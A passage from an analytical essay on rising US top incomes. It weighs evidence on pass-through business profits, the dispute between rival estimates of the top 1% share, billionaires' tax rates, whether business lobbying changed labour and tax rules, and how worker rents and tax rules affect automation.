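It is hard to tell from a tax return whether these owners live off their work or their capital, so Smith and colleagues looked at what happened when owners died. They found owners who died before old age, having earned over $1 million in the previous year, and compared their firms with similar ones whose owners survived. The two groups' profits had moved together until the deaths. Afterward, profits at the firms that lost their owners fell by 82% relative to the comparison firms and did not recover. When owners retired, profits fell by 83%. Averaging across groups of top earners, Smith and colleagues conclude that about three quarters of top pass-through profit comes from the owner's "human capital" and a quarter from financial capital.

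This counts against the bargaining explanation, because an owner who runs the firm has no board to outmanoeuvre. But Smith and colleagues define human capital as everything an owner cannot pass on, including reputation, connections and the ability to extract rents. If a distributor makes its money through the owner's friendship with a brewery, the profit disappears when the owner dies, just as it would if the owner had been a brilliant manager. The deaths therefore show that the profit depended on the owner, but not how much of it the owner produced.

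About 30% of the growth in this income since 2001 came from companies that switched to pass-through form, which moved their profits onto the owners' tax returns. Much of the rest came from higher output per worker, as explanations based on talent or technology would predict. Owners also took a larger share of what their firms produced. This may be because their skills became more important or because their employees lost bargaining power, and the tax records do not show which. The data also do not cover the 1980s and 1990s, when top wages grew fastest.

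### How far did the top share rise?

Changes in how the rich report their income also make it harder to estimate how much they receive. Since 1986 the tax code has favoured pass-through companies. In the year a company switches to pass-through status, its wage bill typically drops by 2.3% of sales while its profits rise by 1.7%, because owners start taking their pay as profit. Tax-return data can therefore show a change in the size or composition of top incomes when only the reporting has changed.

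In the original series by Piketty and Saez, which counts only income reported on tax returns, the top 1%'s share rose from 8.4% in 1960 to 17.6% in 2019. The series leaves out a large part of national income, including income that people hide from the tax authorities, profits that tax rules exempt, employers' contributions to health insurance and earnings inside pension accounts. Two teams have tried to estimate who receives this missing income, and their results differ widely. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and government transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter find that it rose only from 8% to 9%.

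Both teams accept that the income shown on tax returns became much more concentrated. In *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) argue that the flat result therefore requires the remaining income to have become much more equal. Suppose half of all income appears on tax returns and the top 1% start with 8% of each half. If their share of the half on tax returns rises to 14%, their overall share stays at 8% only if their share of the other half falls to 2%. Some equalisation of that other half is plausible, because health insurance and public health programmes reach most of the population and have grown a lot. The dispute is mainly about three other items.

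The largest disagreement is over income that people fail to report, according to Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*. Audits find only some of it, so both teams have to guess who has the rest. If a restaurant owner reports $100,000 and hides $900,000, the hidden money appears to belong to the comfortable middle class when researchers rank people by reported income, but to the top 1% when they rank people by true income. Auten and Splinter assign much more of the unreported income to people lower down than their critics do. Equitable Growth considers the critics' method closer to recent research on tax evasion.

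Another item is business profit that escapes tax because generous depreciation rules let firms deduct the cost of buildings and equipment faster than these wear out. (The same rules make machines cheaper relative to workers.) In July 2024, Piketty, Saez and Zucman reported in *Income Inequality in the United States* that Auten and Splinter had assigned the untaxed income of partnerships to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than partners. In remarks translated by the Japanese blog himaginary (2024), Zucman put the amount at about $400 billion in 2019 and complained that it had gone to Uber drivers and small farmers instead of the owners of large oil and property businesses. The objection is serious, but $400 billion was only about 2% of national income. Even if all of it belonged to the top 1%, moving it would raise their share by about two percentage points, and the two teams' estimates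 are six points apart.

The last item is government spending on things like defence and roads, which nobody receives as income. Suppose it amounts to a fifth of national income. Dividing it equally per person gives the top 1% of people 1% of it, while dividing it in proportion to income may give them 15%. That choice alone changes their overall share by almost three points. Equitable Growth objects that Auten and Splinter's treatment of this spending and of budget deficits raises the incomes of the bottom half considerably without much evidence, but no method of dividing up defence spending has much evidence behind it. The choice of method also has no bearing on why executives' pay rose.

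Auten and Splinter have defended their result throughout. In a reply reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), they wrote that they had already added depreciation data at their critics' suggestion and that other plausible assumptions changed top shares little. In September 2024, Piketty and colleagues revised their July comment to call the partnership problem an "empirical issue" rather than an "error", but they did not withdraw the objection. *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) reconsiders from first principles what should count as income. Kopczuk had earlier told The Economist, in *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the competing papers gave "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be".

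The true increase probably lies between the two estimates, since the partnership correction raises the lower one and many of the remaining choices are matters of judgement. The dispute matters less for the causes of high pay than the headlines suggest, because the top share can stay nearly flat after taxes and transfers even if pay before them rises a lot. Any explanation still has to account for top wages growing far faster than everyone else's before 2000. Hidden business profits do not affect that finding, since employers report wages directly to the government.

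### What billionaires pay in tax

Much of the income of the very richest is profit that their companies keep. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their personal, business, estate and gift tax returns. It divided all the taxes they paid, including their share of corporate tax, by their economic income, which includes undistributed profits. The resulting rate fell from 30% in 2010–2017 to 24% in 2018–2020. In the later period, the whole population paid 30% on average, and people with the highest incomes from work paid 45%.

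A simplified example shows where a rate of 24% can come from. An owner's share of a company's profits is $100 million. On that share, the company pays $21 million in federal corporate tax and distributes $10 million as dividends, on which the owner pays about $2.4 million. The total is $23.4 million, or about 23%, before any state taxes. The owner owes no personal tax on the rest unless they sell shares. The 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%, which fits the timing of the fall. Balkir and colleagues attribute the fall partly to lower rates and partly to a smaller share of business income being taxable.

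Other estimates are higher. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation puts the average rate of the richest Americans at 34%, higher than any other group's, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Jayakumar's *How the Richest People in America Avoid Paying Taxes* (2025). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the 24% figure rests on flawed methods and that tax rates still rise with income once these are corrected. Part of the dispute is whether to subtract government benefits from the taxes that poorer people pay. Zucman, in *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?*, accepts that this lowers the working class's rate but replies that it barely changes the middle class's. Benefits don't affect the comparison with people on very high salaries, where the gap is 21 points.

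Lower taxes explain only a little of the recent growth in billionaires' wealth. Balkir and colleagues report that the top 400 gave 0.6% of their wealth to charity each year, equal to 11% of their economic income, so their income was about 5.5% of their wealth. A 24% tax on that income takes 1.3% of their wealth a year, and a 30% tax would take 1.6%. The difference, 0.3% of their wealth a year, is small compared with what rising share prices have added since. The estate tax later recovers little of these gains. Members of the top 400 who died paid 7% of their wealth in estate tax if they were single and 0.8% if they were married.

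## Whether organised money changed the rules

In the 1980s Congress cut taxes on the rich, let the minimum wage lose value and left union law unchanged. *How wage suppression was caused by policy decisions* (Economic Policy Institute, 2021) argues that policymakers made such choices on behalf of the rich and corporations, but most of its evidence is about how the policies affected wages, not why Congress chose them.

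### What a claim of capture has to show

A claim of capture has three parts: a group's money or organisation gives it access to lawmakers or control over what they vote on, this leads lawmakers to change a rule or fail to change one, and incomes shift as a result.

Spending records can show that a group sought access, but not that it changed anything, because groups also lobby for laws that would have passed anyway and donate to politicians who already agree with them. To identify a group's influence, we need some idea of how the same politicians would have voted without the pressure. Influence over which bills get introduced is even harder to detect, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no votes to study. To measure how a rule change affected people's incomes, we also need to estimate what they would have earned without it, as economists have done for unions and the minimum wage.

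The effects at each step must also be multiplied together. Suppose that union decline caused 20% of a rise in inequality, that a certain bill would have prevented a quarter of the decline, and that lobbying raised the bill's chance of failing by 40 percentage points, from 40% to 80%. On average, lobbying against that bill accounts for 20% × 25% × 40%, or 2%, of the rise. A clear case of capture can therefore explain very little of the rise by itself. Anyone who blames capture for most of it has to find many such cases, or a few with much larger effects.

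### Winning by blocking

In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), the political scientists Hacker and Pierson make the best-known argument for capture. They argue that American business organised on a new scale in the 1970s. The number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 by 1982. Meanwhile unions, the main organised lobby for people on ordinary pay, were losing members.

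Business won some changes in the law, including tax cuts and the 1999 repeal of the Depression-era separation between commercial and investment banks. But the main mechanism in Hacker and Pierson's argument is policy drift, in which the economy changes while a rule stays the same. The people who gain from this only have to block attempts to update the rule.

Stopping a bill is fairly easy in Washington. A bill has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and a minority in the Senate can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote on the bill. Ending debate, known as cloture, now takes 60 of the 100 senators. Almost 700 cloture votes have failed since 1947, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2021). By Hacker and Pierson's count, senators filibustered about 8% of major bills in the 1960s and 70% in the 2000s.

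In 1993 the board that sets American accounting standards proposed that companies count executives' stock options as an expense. It backed down after executives and members of Congress pressed it to. Because the board had announced its plan, we know more than usual about what would have happened without that pressure. It is less clear that the rule would have restrained executive pay, since it would have changed how companies reported options without limiting what they could give.

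Drift can also hurt people with high incomes. Congress used to set income-tax brackets in fixed dollars, so inflation pushed people into higher brackets even when their real pay had not risen. A 1981 law tied the brackets to prices from 1985, but Congress has never done the same for the federal minimum wage. The contrast fits Hacker and Pierson's argument, but far more voters pay income tax than earn the minimum wage, so ordinary vote-seeking could also explain it.

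Courts also contribute to policy drift. *The Supreme Court as an Agent of Policy Drift* describes their part in labour law, which most accounts overlook. Lobbying of legislators cannot directly explain judges' decisions, although organised groups also try to influence who becomes a judge.

*Equality Misunderstood*, in the Claremont Review of Books, criticises Hacker and Pierson for never really refuting the economic explanations of top pay, such as larger markets for scarce talent. This is a fair objection to any claim about the size of the political effect, because even if business blocked a rule, someone still has to estimate how much the rule would have lowered top pay.

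### The labour bill of 1978

Unions' best chance to reverse their decline came in 1977, when Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, was president and his party had large majorities in Congress. The law already forbade employers to sack workers for organising, but the penalty was small. *“Compulsory Unionism” and Its Critics* (Shelton, 2017) explains that an employer who lost such a case had only to rehire the worker with back pay. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, typically took a year or more to decide a case, and defeating the company's appeal took another year.

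Suppose a union would cost a firm $1 million a year in higher pay, and the firm illegally sacks five organisers who each earn $12,000 a year. After two years it owes them $120,000 in back pay. If the sackings frighten everyone else out of joining, the firm has avoided $2 million in higher pay over the same period.

The bill would have made sacking organisers more expensive and reduced delays. It would have enlarged the Board from five members to seven, set deadlines for union elections and given organisers some access to workers on company premises. Sacked organisers would have received double back pay under the House version and one and a half times back pay under the Senate's. Offenders could also have lost federal contracts for up to three years. In the example, double back pay comes to only $240,000, so the threat of losing contracts would have mattered more, at least for firms that sold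 to the government.

The House passed the bill easily, and it left the Senate committee in January 1978. Carter then gave priority to the Panama Canal treaty, which delayed debate on the bill for months. Opponents used the time to campaign against it. The US Chamber of Commerce formed a National Action Committee with dozens of other groups, including the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the National Right to Work Committee, which campaigns against compulsory union fees. The Right to Work Committee estimated that it sent 12 million postcards, concentrating on the states of undecided senators. The coalition also gave senators a 700-page volume of more than 300 hostile newspaper editorials, almost half of which its own members had written and distributed. The two sides spent roughly $8 million in total, of which about $1 million came from unions.

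Senators held six cloture votes that June, which the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists:

| Date | For ending debate | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 42 | 47 |
| 8 June | 49 | 41 |
| 13 June | 54 | 43 |
| 14 June | 58 | 41 |
| 15 June | 58 | 39 |
| 22 June | 53 | 45 |

The bill had a majority from the second vote onwards, but its sponsors needed 60 votes to end the filibuster. They weakened the bill after the second vote and came within two votes of that number. Even the Chamber of Commerce, in its column *The Voice of Business*, saw the need for a filibuster as a sign of how much influence unions still had.

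The margin was two votes, so the campaign could easily have decided the outcome. To show that it did, we would need to find two senators who would have voted yes without it. Shelton says public pressure made a yes vote too risky for two wavering Democrats, Dale Bumpers of Arkansas and Russell Long of Louisiana. But unions were weak and unpopular in both southern states, so both men might have voted no anyway. Both parties split on 14 June, when fourteen Republicans voted to end debate and fifteen Democrats voted against. Most of the opposition came from southern and western states with right-to-work laws.

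Opponents also used inflation as an argument against the bill. Orrin Hatch, who was leading the filibuster, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Battle Over Labor Law Reform* that the bill would bring double-digit inflation and harm small firms. Jacob Javits, a Republican who supported the bill, replied that it exempted about three quarters of businesses with employees. Hatch answered that it covered 80% of employees. Both figures could be right, because most firms are tiny and most people work for bigger ones. Javits thought big business had panicked small employers into opposing the bill, while Hatch thought small employers had stirred up big business.

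Shelton gives more weight to ideas than to direct lobbying. He argues that the filibuster would have failed if many Americans had not come to believe that unions had too much power. Rising prices encouraged that belief, as did strikes by teachers and other public employees, although the bill applied only to private firms. The Right to Work Committee had also spent years promoting it by suing on behalf of dissenting teachers and publicising their cases. Public opinion was therefore only partly independent of organised influence.

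Unions had failed to change labour law even before business built up its lobbying in the 1970s. In February 1966 a Senate filibuster blocked their attempt to repeal the clause that lets states pass right-to-work laws. The two votes to end the filibuster were 51–48 and 50–49, short of the 67 needed, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019), a history and politics blog. The Chamber lobbied heavily then too. Warren (2011) points out that unions failed to win labour-law reform for six decades, whether they were strong or weak. The Senate's rules and the South's hostility to unions explain six decades of failure better than business's mobilisation in the 1970s does. However, the 1978 bill was much more modest and came much closer to passing, so the business campaign may have mattered more that year.

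Nobody knows how many members the law would have gained for unions. It could not have stopped factories from closing, but it might have helped most at firms like J. P. Stevens, a textile company that had repeatedly broken existing labour law and had more than 80 plants, mostly in the South.

### Whose wishes come true

A case study can't show whether 1978 was typical. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) looked for a general pattern across 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured some change in national policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and measured whether interest groups leaned for or against the change. Then they checked whether the change took place within four years.

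Their model has the form

chance of change = constant + a × support among average citizens + b × support among the affluent + c × alignment of interest groups

The estimates depend heavily on whether all three groups are in the equation together:

| Whose preferences | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
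| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page find that the wishes of average citizens seem to predict policy well when considered alone, but predict almost nothing once their model holds constant the wishes of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. They conclude that affluent people and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, and that average citizens have little or none.

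Bashir (2015) argues that the data can't support such a sharp contrast. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94 in the surveys, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for errors common to both groups. Only the cases where the two groups differ can show which has more influence, and when there are few such cases, a regression's estimate of one group's influence can easily include the other's.

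To test this, Bashir generated artificial data in which the coefficient for influence was about 0.4 for average citizens and 0.76 for the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still estimated the influence of average citizens at essentially zero in more than 20% of the trials. The evidence favours very low influence, but the published result is only about two and a half times more likely if the true coefficient for average citizens is 0.03 than if it is about 0.4. Even in Bashir's artificial data, the affluent have nearly twice the influence of average citizens.

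Another objection is that affluent and middle-income Americans rarely disagree, and neither group clearly prevails when they do. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy's *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (2026) cites a later study which found that the two groups wanted different things on only about 10% of the policies. Bashir finds that when they did disagree, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent.

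Gilens and Page respond to the point about agreement by distinguishing between getting what you want and having influence. If average citizens get a policy only because richer people also want it, they have what Gilens and Page call democracy by coincidence, and could lose the policy if the rich change their minds.

Equal win rates are also weaker evidence of equal influence than they seem. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes (33%) took place, so a group that opposed every proposal would have "won" 67% of the time even with no influence. Bashir notes that when the groups disagree, average citizens more often prefer the status quo, so some of their wins may have come from gridlock.

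The study has more basic limits as evidence for a theory of capture. The 90th percentile of income includes many accountants and senior nurses, and surveys contain too few people from the top 1% to measure what they want. Pollsters also ask about policies in the news, and rarely about penalties for sacking union organisers or how officials review mergers. The full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. When neither the rich nor average citizens wanted a change, it still happened 23% of the time. The result for interest groups bears more directly on capture, but organised groups may take up causes that already have a good chance of succeeding.

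### What lobbying buys

If lobbying influences policy, firms that lobby should benefit financially. The most quoted estimate of their return concerns a 2004 tax law that let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz compared what companies spent lobbying for the tax break with what they saved, and estimated a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent.

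That figure holds only if the tax break would not have passed without the lobbying. If it would have passed anyway, the return was zero. If the lobbying raised its chances from 50% to 51%, the expected return was 1% of $220, or $2.20 for each dollar, which would still have more than doubled the firms' money. Lobbying can therefore be a sensible investment even when it hardly ever changes a law, so a high return per dollar doesn't show that money controls tax policy.

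How little companies spend on lobbying is another reason to doubt that each extra dollar brings in anything like $220. Kenworthy puts total US lobbying spending at about $3.5 billion a year, which is small beside the taxes and subsidies at stake. If companies could turn $1 into $220, they would presumably spend far more. Some may hold back in the hope that competitors will pay for the lobbying, but a firm seeking a tax break for itself alone can't expect competitors to lobby for it.

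Kenworthy concludes from the wider research that scholars have found very little evidence that lobbying or campaign contributions sway policy. But simple comparisons of spending and results could miss a real effect or exaggerate one. Money will seem useless even when it helps if groups spend most on the fights they are most likely to lose, and it will seem more powerful than it is if they mainly fund their allies. A good test needs lobbying to change for a reason unrelated to the policy at stake. For example, a firm's lobbyist might lose access when a senator they used to work for dies. If the firm then lost tax breaks more often than similar firms did, the access probably had value.

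### Four rules, and who wanted them changed

Several developments in the 1970s could explain the new rules without capture. Inflation had reached double digits by late 1974. It eroded the value of any amount fixed in dollars, made union pay rises look like a cause of high prices and pushed taxpayers into higher brackets. Foreign competitors were taking business from unionised factories. Conservative southern Democrats, and later the Republicans who replaced many of them, gave business a larger bloc of sympathetic votes. Economists were also growing more sceptical of regulation.

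Evidence of capture is strongest for unions, because the 1978 campaign is well documented and targeted a specific bill, which failed by two votes. Yet capture probably explains only part of the decline. Kenworthy notes that American union membership began to fall in the 1950s, and that since the late 1970s it has fallen at least as fast in most other rich countries. Organised employers helped to block a bill that could have helped unions, but trade, the decline of manufacturing and voters' distrust of unions also contributed a good deal to the decline.

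The evidence is thinner for the minimum wage, because inflation reduces its value whenever Congress does nothing. Ronald Reagan openly opposed raising it, and George H. W. Bush vetoed one increase in 1989 before signing a smaller one. Employers lobbied against increases, which may have discouraged Congress from trying sooner, but the opposition of two elected presidents explains much of the delay even without the lobbying.

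Antitrust is the hardest case to judge. Much of the change came from judges and officials who adopted Robert Bork's view, set out in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), that the law should protect consumers and not small competitors. Ideas of this kind could prevail against organised money, as they did in 1978 when Congress deregulated the airlines although most of the large ones opposed it. But Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Luigi Zingales argue that voters never asked for weaker antitrust enforcement, and that academic ideas had little effect except where they suited big business. Organised money can also fund ideas, through research grants and think tanks. The evidence fits a mixture of honest persuasion and business influence, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

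Taxes on high incomes fell in two steps, with rather different politics. The first cut, in 1981, came during a tax revolt. Californians had voted to cap their property taxes in June 1978, the month the labour bill failed. The 1986 law, which lowered the top rate to 28%, had support from both parties and abolished many tax breaks that lobbyists had defended. Kenworthy adds that Japan and Norway made similar cuts to their top rates, although inequality there barely increased. Governments may have worried that companies and investors would move abroad. Such fear gives business power even without lobbying, although few firms have actually left.

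The 2001 tax cut is a better case for capture. Hacker and Pierson cite internal memos in which George W. Bush's administration acknowledged that the public would rather spend the money on things like health care and education. About a third of the cut went to the richest 1%. This is some evidence that the policy served the top against what most people wanted. But wages at the very top had grown fastest before 2000, so the tax cut can't explain their rise. Fewer voters also now say that upper-income people pay too little tax.

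### Does inequality feed on itself?

The divergence could have made capture easier, even if capture did little to start it. The top 0.01% of campaign donors supplied about 10% of contributions in the early 1980s and 50% in 2024, according to Kenworthy. Weaker unions also mean a weaker lobby for everyone else. In Cato Unbound's *The Power Politics of Inequality*, Brink Lindsey suspects that policy tilted towards the rich partly because nothing replaced unions as a political force. He says he came to this view reluctantly, because he thinks collective bargaining did great harm to American industry. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift can change politics as well as policy. For example, an outdated labour law shrinks unions, which are then less able to get the law updated.

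How much such a loop matters depends on its strength. Suppose the top 1%'s share of income rises by one percentage point for some outside reason, and the extra political influence leads to policies that raise it by another 0.3 points. Those 0.3 points add 0.09 more, and so on. The total is

initial rise ÷ (1 − feedback) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43 points

If each one-point rise in inequality leads to a further 0.3 points, the loop makes the initial rise about 40% larger and then fades out. Inequality keeps growing without limit only if each point leads to at least one more.

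Kenworthy finds little sign of the effects that a strong feedback loop between inequality and political influence should produce. In Gilens's data, the gap in influence between affluent and other Americans was small under Lyndon Johnson and larger under Reagan and Bill Clinton, but it narrowed under George W. Bush, when inequality was higher. The gap is also about the same in rich countries with very different levels of inequality. Across American states, the top 1%'s share of income is almost uncorrelated with the tax rate they pay (−0.03). In California their share rose from 10% in 1979 to 24% in 2015, yet the state now taxes them more heavily than all but one other. Kenworthy suspects that in the 1970s the rich already had about as much influence as money can buy.

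The surveys used in these tests don't capture the views of the very rich. California has liberal voters as well as billionaires, so comparing states at one moment can't separate the influence of voters from that of wealth. The tests are also weak evidence against Hacker and Pierson, who attribute the change to business organisation, which grew before inequality did. The top tax rate fell in the early 1980s, when inequality was still near its low point. That timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality led to the tax cuts, but it is what we would expect if newly organised businesses had won them.

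A better test would follow the same states over time while something changed the political power of money but not the local economy. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling did roughly this, because it struck down bans on corporate election spending in the states that had them and changed much less elsewhere. If capture is strong, taxes and labour laws in the states that lost their bans should then have moved further towards what business wanted than those in other states. Testing the whole loop would also require checking whether top incomes pulled away from the rest faster in the states that lost their bans.

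## How power and tax rules shape which jobs are automated

Rules on pay and taxes affect which workers a firm gains most by replacing, no matter who brought those rules about. The firm compares the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker, and the worker's cost depends on union contracts, licences and payroll taxes as well as skill. If a firm buys robots because a union has won high pay, neither technology nor institutions alone can explain what happens to its workers.

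### When a profitable machine is wasteful

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies how worker rents, or pay above a worker's next best alternative, affect automation. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed it in May 2026.

Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker's next best job pays $20, and a machine can do the work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by buying the machine. The worker moves to the other job and loses $7, so the two together are $4 worse off. Society as a whole loses the same $4, because it uses up $24 worth of equipment to free a worker who then produces only $20 worth of something else. This kind of waste occurs whenever

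pay in the job > cost of the machine > pay in the next best job

If the machine cost $28, the firm would not buy it. If it cost $18, the firm would save $9 and the worker would still lose $7, so society would gain $2.

Replacing people who earn more than they could elsewhere creates some waste. A firm that has to pay $27 an hour hires only as long as each extra worker adds at least $27 an hour, while in the $20 jobs the last worker hired adds only $20. So the economy already has too few of the better-paid jobs, and automation removes more of them.

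The worker could save the job by accepting $23, which would leave both sides better off than the machine would. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that wages do not adjust enough for this to happen. For example, a union contract may fix one wage for a whole company, or a firm may pay extra so that its workers have something to lose if they slack off. But when unions and firms bargain over the number of jobs as well as pay, they can agree to keep every job worth keeping. Even then, the worker would have to give up at least $3 an hour, so the machine would lower pay without replacing anybody.

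There is also no waste if the extra $7 makes up for danger or night shifts. The worker then loses nothing by moving to the easier job, and society gains the $3 the firm saves.

### Looking for the lost rents

Nobody can observe what each worker could have earned elsewhere, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of lost rents in two ways. Both methods use the 500 groups of workers and the measure of task displacement from their earlier research.

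They began by comparing better-paid and worse-paid people within the same group. The worst-paid members have no rents to lose, so their pay should fall only because automation reduces demand for the whole group. People higher up should lose more, because some of them also drop from good jobs to ordinary ones. The data fit this pattern. For every 10 percentage points of task displacement, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group, relative to groups that lost fewer tasks. Between the group's 70th and 90th percentiles, it fell by 25% to 30%. At the 99th percentile, it fell by about as little as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

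With more controls, 10 percentage points of displacement lowered a group's average pay by 3.7% more than its 30th-percentile pay. If a group lost that extra 3.7% by losing a tenth of its jobs, those jobs must have paid about 37% more than the workers' alternatives. Adjusting for unpleasant work, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, lowers the estimate to 28%. This adjustment is probably incomplete because the survey gives only an average for each of 49 industries, so a foundry's furnace workers and clerks are treated alike.

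A weaker union could produce the same pattern without any machines. If an employer breaks a union and cuts the pay of everyone who was earning a premium, people in the upper middle of the group lose most. The second method avoids this problem because it holds each job's rent fixed and counts only people's movement between jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the rents from four different signs that a job was a good one to have:

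| Sign that a job pays a rent | Estimated extra pay in the automated jobs |
|---|---|
| It paid more in 1980 than similar workers earned elsewhere | 39% |
| People who lost such a job took a large pay cut in the next one | 20% |
| People rarely left it for another job | 28% |
| People rarely quit it to become unemployed | 45% |

These measures have different weaknesses. An industry may pay more because it hires more able workers, but ability cannot explain why the same person earns less after a layoff. A large pay cut after a layoff may mean that the old job was unpleasant, but then workers should not have been especially reluctant to quit it. The central estimate is 35%, which is also how much more $27 is than $20.

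Imports are another possible cause, since they closed many well-paying factories in the same decades. The regressions control for each group's share of manufacturing jobs and for the growth of its industries, which should remove much of that effect but perhaps not all. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute only part of the loss of good jobs to automation. Most groups moved towards lower-rent jobs after 1980, and automation explains between a third and two thirds of the differences in how far they moved.

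### What the lost rents did to pay and productivity

When Acemoglu and Restrepo put these estimates into a model of the whole economy, automation accounts for 52% of the rise in between-group inequality from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the displaced groups' labour contributes 42 percentage points and lost rents contribute 10. Lost rents therefore make up about a fifth of automation's contribution and about a tenth of the total rise in between-group inequality. The MIT News article *Study* (Dizikes, 2026) instead attributes about a fifth of the overall growth in income inequality to them.

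The 10 points measure how much pay people lost because their old jobs paid rents, not how much automation would have been avoided if those jobs had paid no more than other jobs. High wages may have been the only reason some of the machines were worth buying, and the 42 points include those machines' effect on labour demand. The split therefore does not separate the effect of technology from that of power.

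Lost rents help most in explaining why some people's pay fell. In the model, automation lowers the real wages of men without a college degree by 2.4% if lost rents are left out and by 8% if they are included. The actual fall was 6.5%. For women without a degree, including lost rents turns a predicted gain of 2.4% into a loss of 2.2%. Their wages actually rose by 10.6%, so something else must have raised them.

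Automation saved firms enough to raise productivity by about 3%, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain. The same worker and machine can show where these percentages come from. Acemoglu and Restrepo again assume that machines cut the cost of each automated task by 30%, as industrial robots did in manufacturing. If the next best job pays $20, the result depends on the size of the rent:

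| Extra pay | Wage | Machine's cost | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Share of gain offset in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 | $16.80 | $7.20 | $4 | $3.20 | about 60% |
| 35% | $27 | $18.90 | $8.10 | $7 | $1.10 | 90% |
| 50% | $30 | $21.00 | $9.00 | $10 | −$1.00 | about 115% |

The 60% and 90% figures assume two different sizes of rent, and the true figure could lie outside that range. The share offset also depends on the assumed cost saving, which comes from one technology in one sector. If machines saved 50%, the worker's $7 loss would offset only about half of the firm's $13.50 saving. On the central figures, the average replacement was barely worthwhile for society, and any machine that saved a firm less than 26% was wasteful.

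### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes also make workers cost more than they receive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective US tax on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% when they count the benefits people lose by working. At 25.5%, a worker who costs an employer $27 an hour receives about $20 in take-home pay and benefits. A machine that costs $24 an hour would therefore replace someone who would have done the job for $21. The replacement is wasteful mainly if the person then stops working, because someone who moves to an equally paid job produces as much there and pays the same tax.

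The effective tax on the returns from equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. About half of that fall came from letting firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. At a 21% tax rate, a firm that deducts the full price of a $100 machine at once saves $21 immediately instead of over several years. It still pays tax on what the machine earns, but for an investment that only just breaks even, the early deduction is worth as much as those later taxes.

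Congress made the immediate deduction permanent in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), which uses a somewhat different method, this lowered the marginal effective tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8% to 3.3% and on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. For equipment that corporations buy with borrowed money, the rate is now −21.2%, which amounts to a subsidy.

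The gap between tax rates on labour and machines overstates the bias toward automation, because labour is taxed on the whole wage and a machine only on its return. Equipment worth $100 loses about $14 of its value each year and has to earn its owners about $4.40 after tax. It must bring in $19.50 a year if the tax is 20% and $18.63 if the tax is 5%, so cutting the tax by three quarters makes the machine only about 4% cheaper to use. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects the 2025 deductions to raise investment by only 1.4%.

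Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would raise employment by 4% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. The labour share in their data fell by seven points between 1980 and 2017, so this large reform would reverse only about a ninth of the fall. Taxes can also explain only part of the rise in pay gaps, because the tax on equipment fell mostly after 2000 and many of the gaps opened earlier. However, in a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick suggests that investment tax breaks between 1981 and 1986 were even more generous than recent ones.

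The case for taxing capital more heavily than labour depends on how much people would cut their saving in response. In the discussion of the paper, Robert Hall argued that they would cut it a great deal, in which case the best tax on capital would be around 10%, the rate that already applied. Restrepo answered that reform still produced gains when he and his co-authors assumed a stronger response. Olivier Blanchard was disappointed to find little direct evidence that the relative taxes on capital and labour affect automation.

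Studies suggest that the faster deductions did not reduce the number of jobs. Zwick reports that firms that bought more equipment because of the deductions also paid more in total wages, and that local employment held steady or rose. One study, however, found that such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. The tax breaks may therefore have widened pay gaps without reducing overall employment.

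Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a tax only on automation that saves little money. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10%, which would raise employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 points. In practice, it is hard to tell which automation will save little. Katz, in another comment on the paper, gives the example of self-driving lorries, which might at first save little and displace many drivers, but later make transport so cheap that new markets and jobs appear. Zwick expects accountants would soon learn to relabel taxed automation to avoid the tax.

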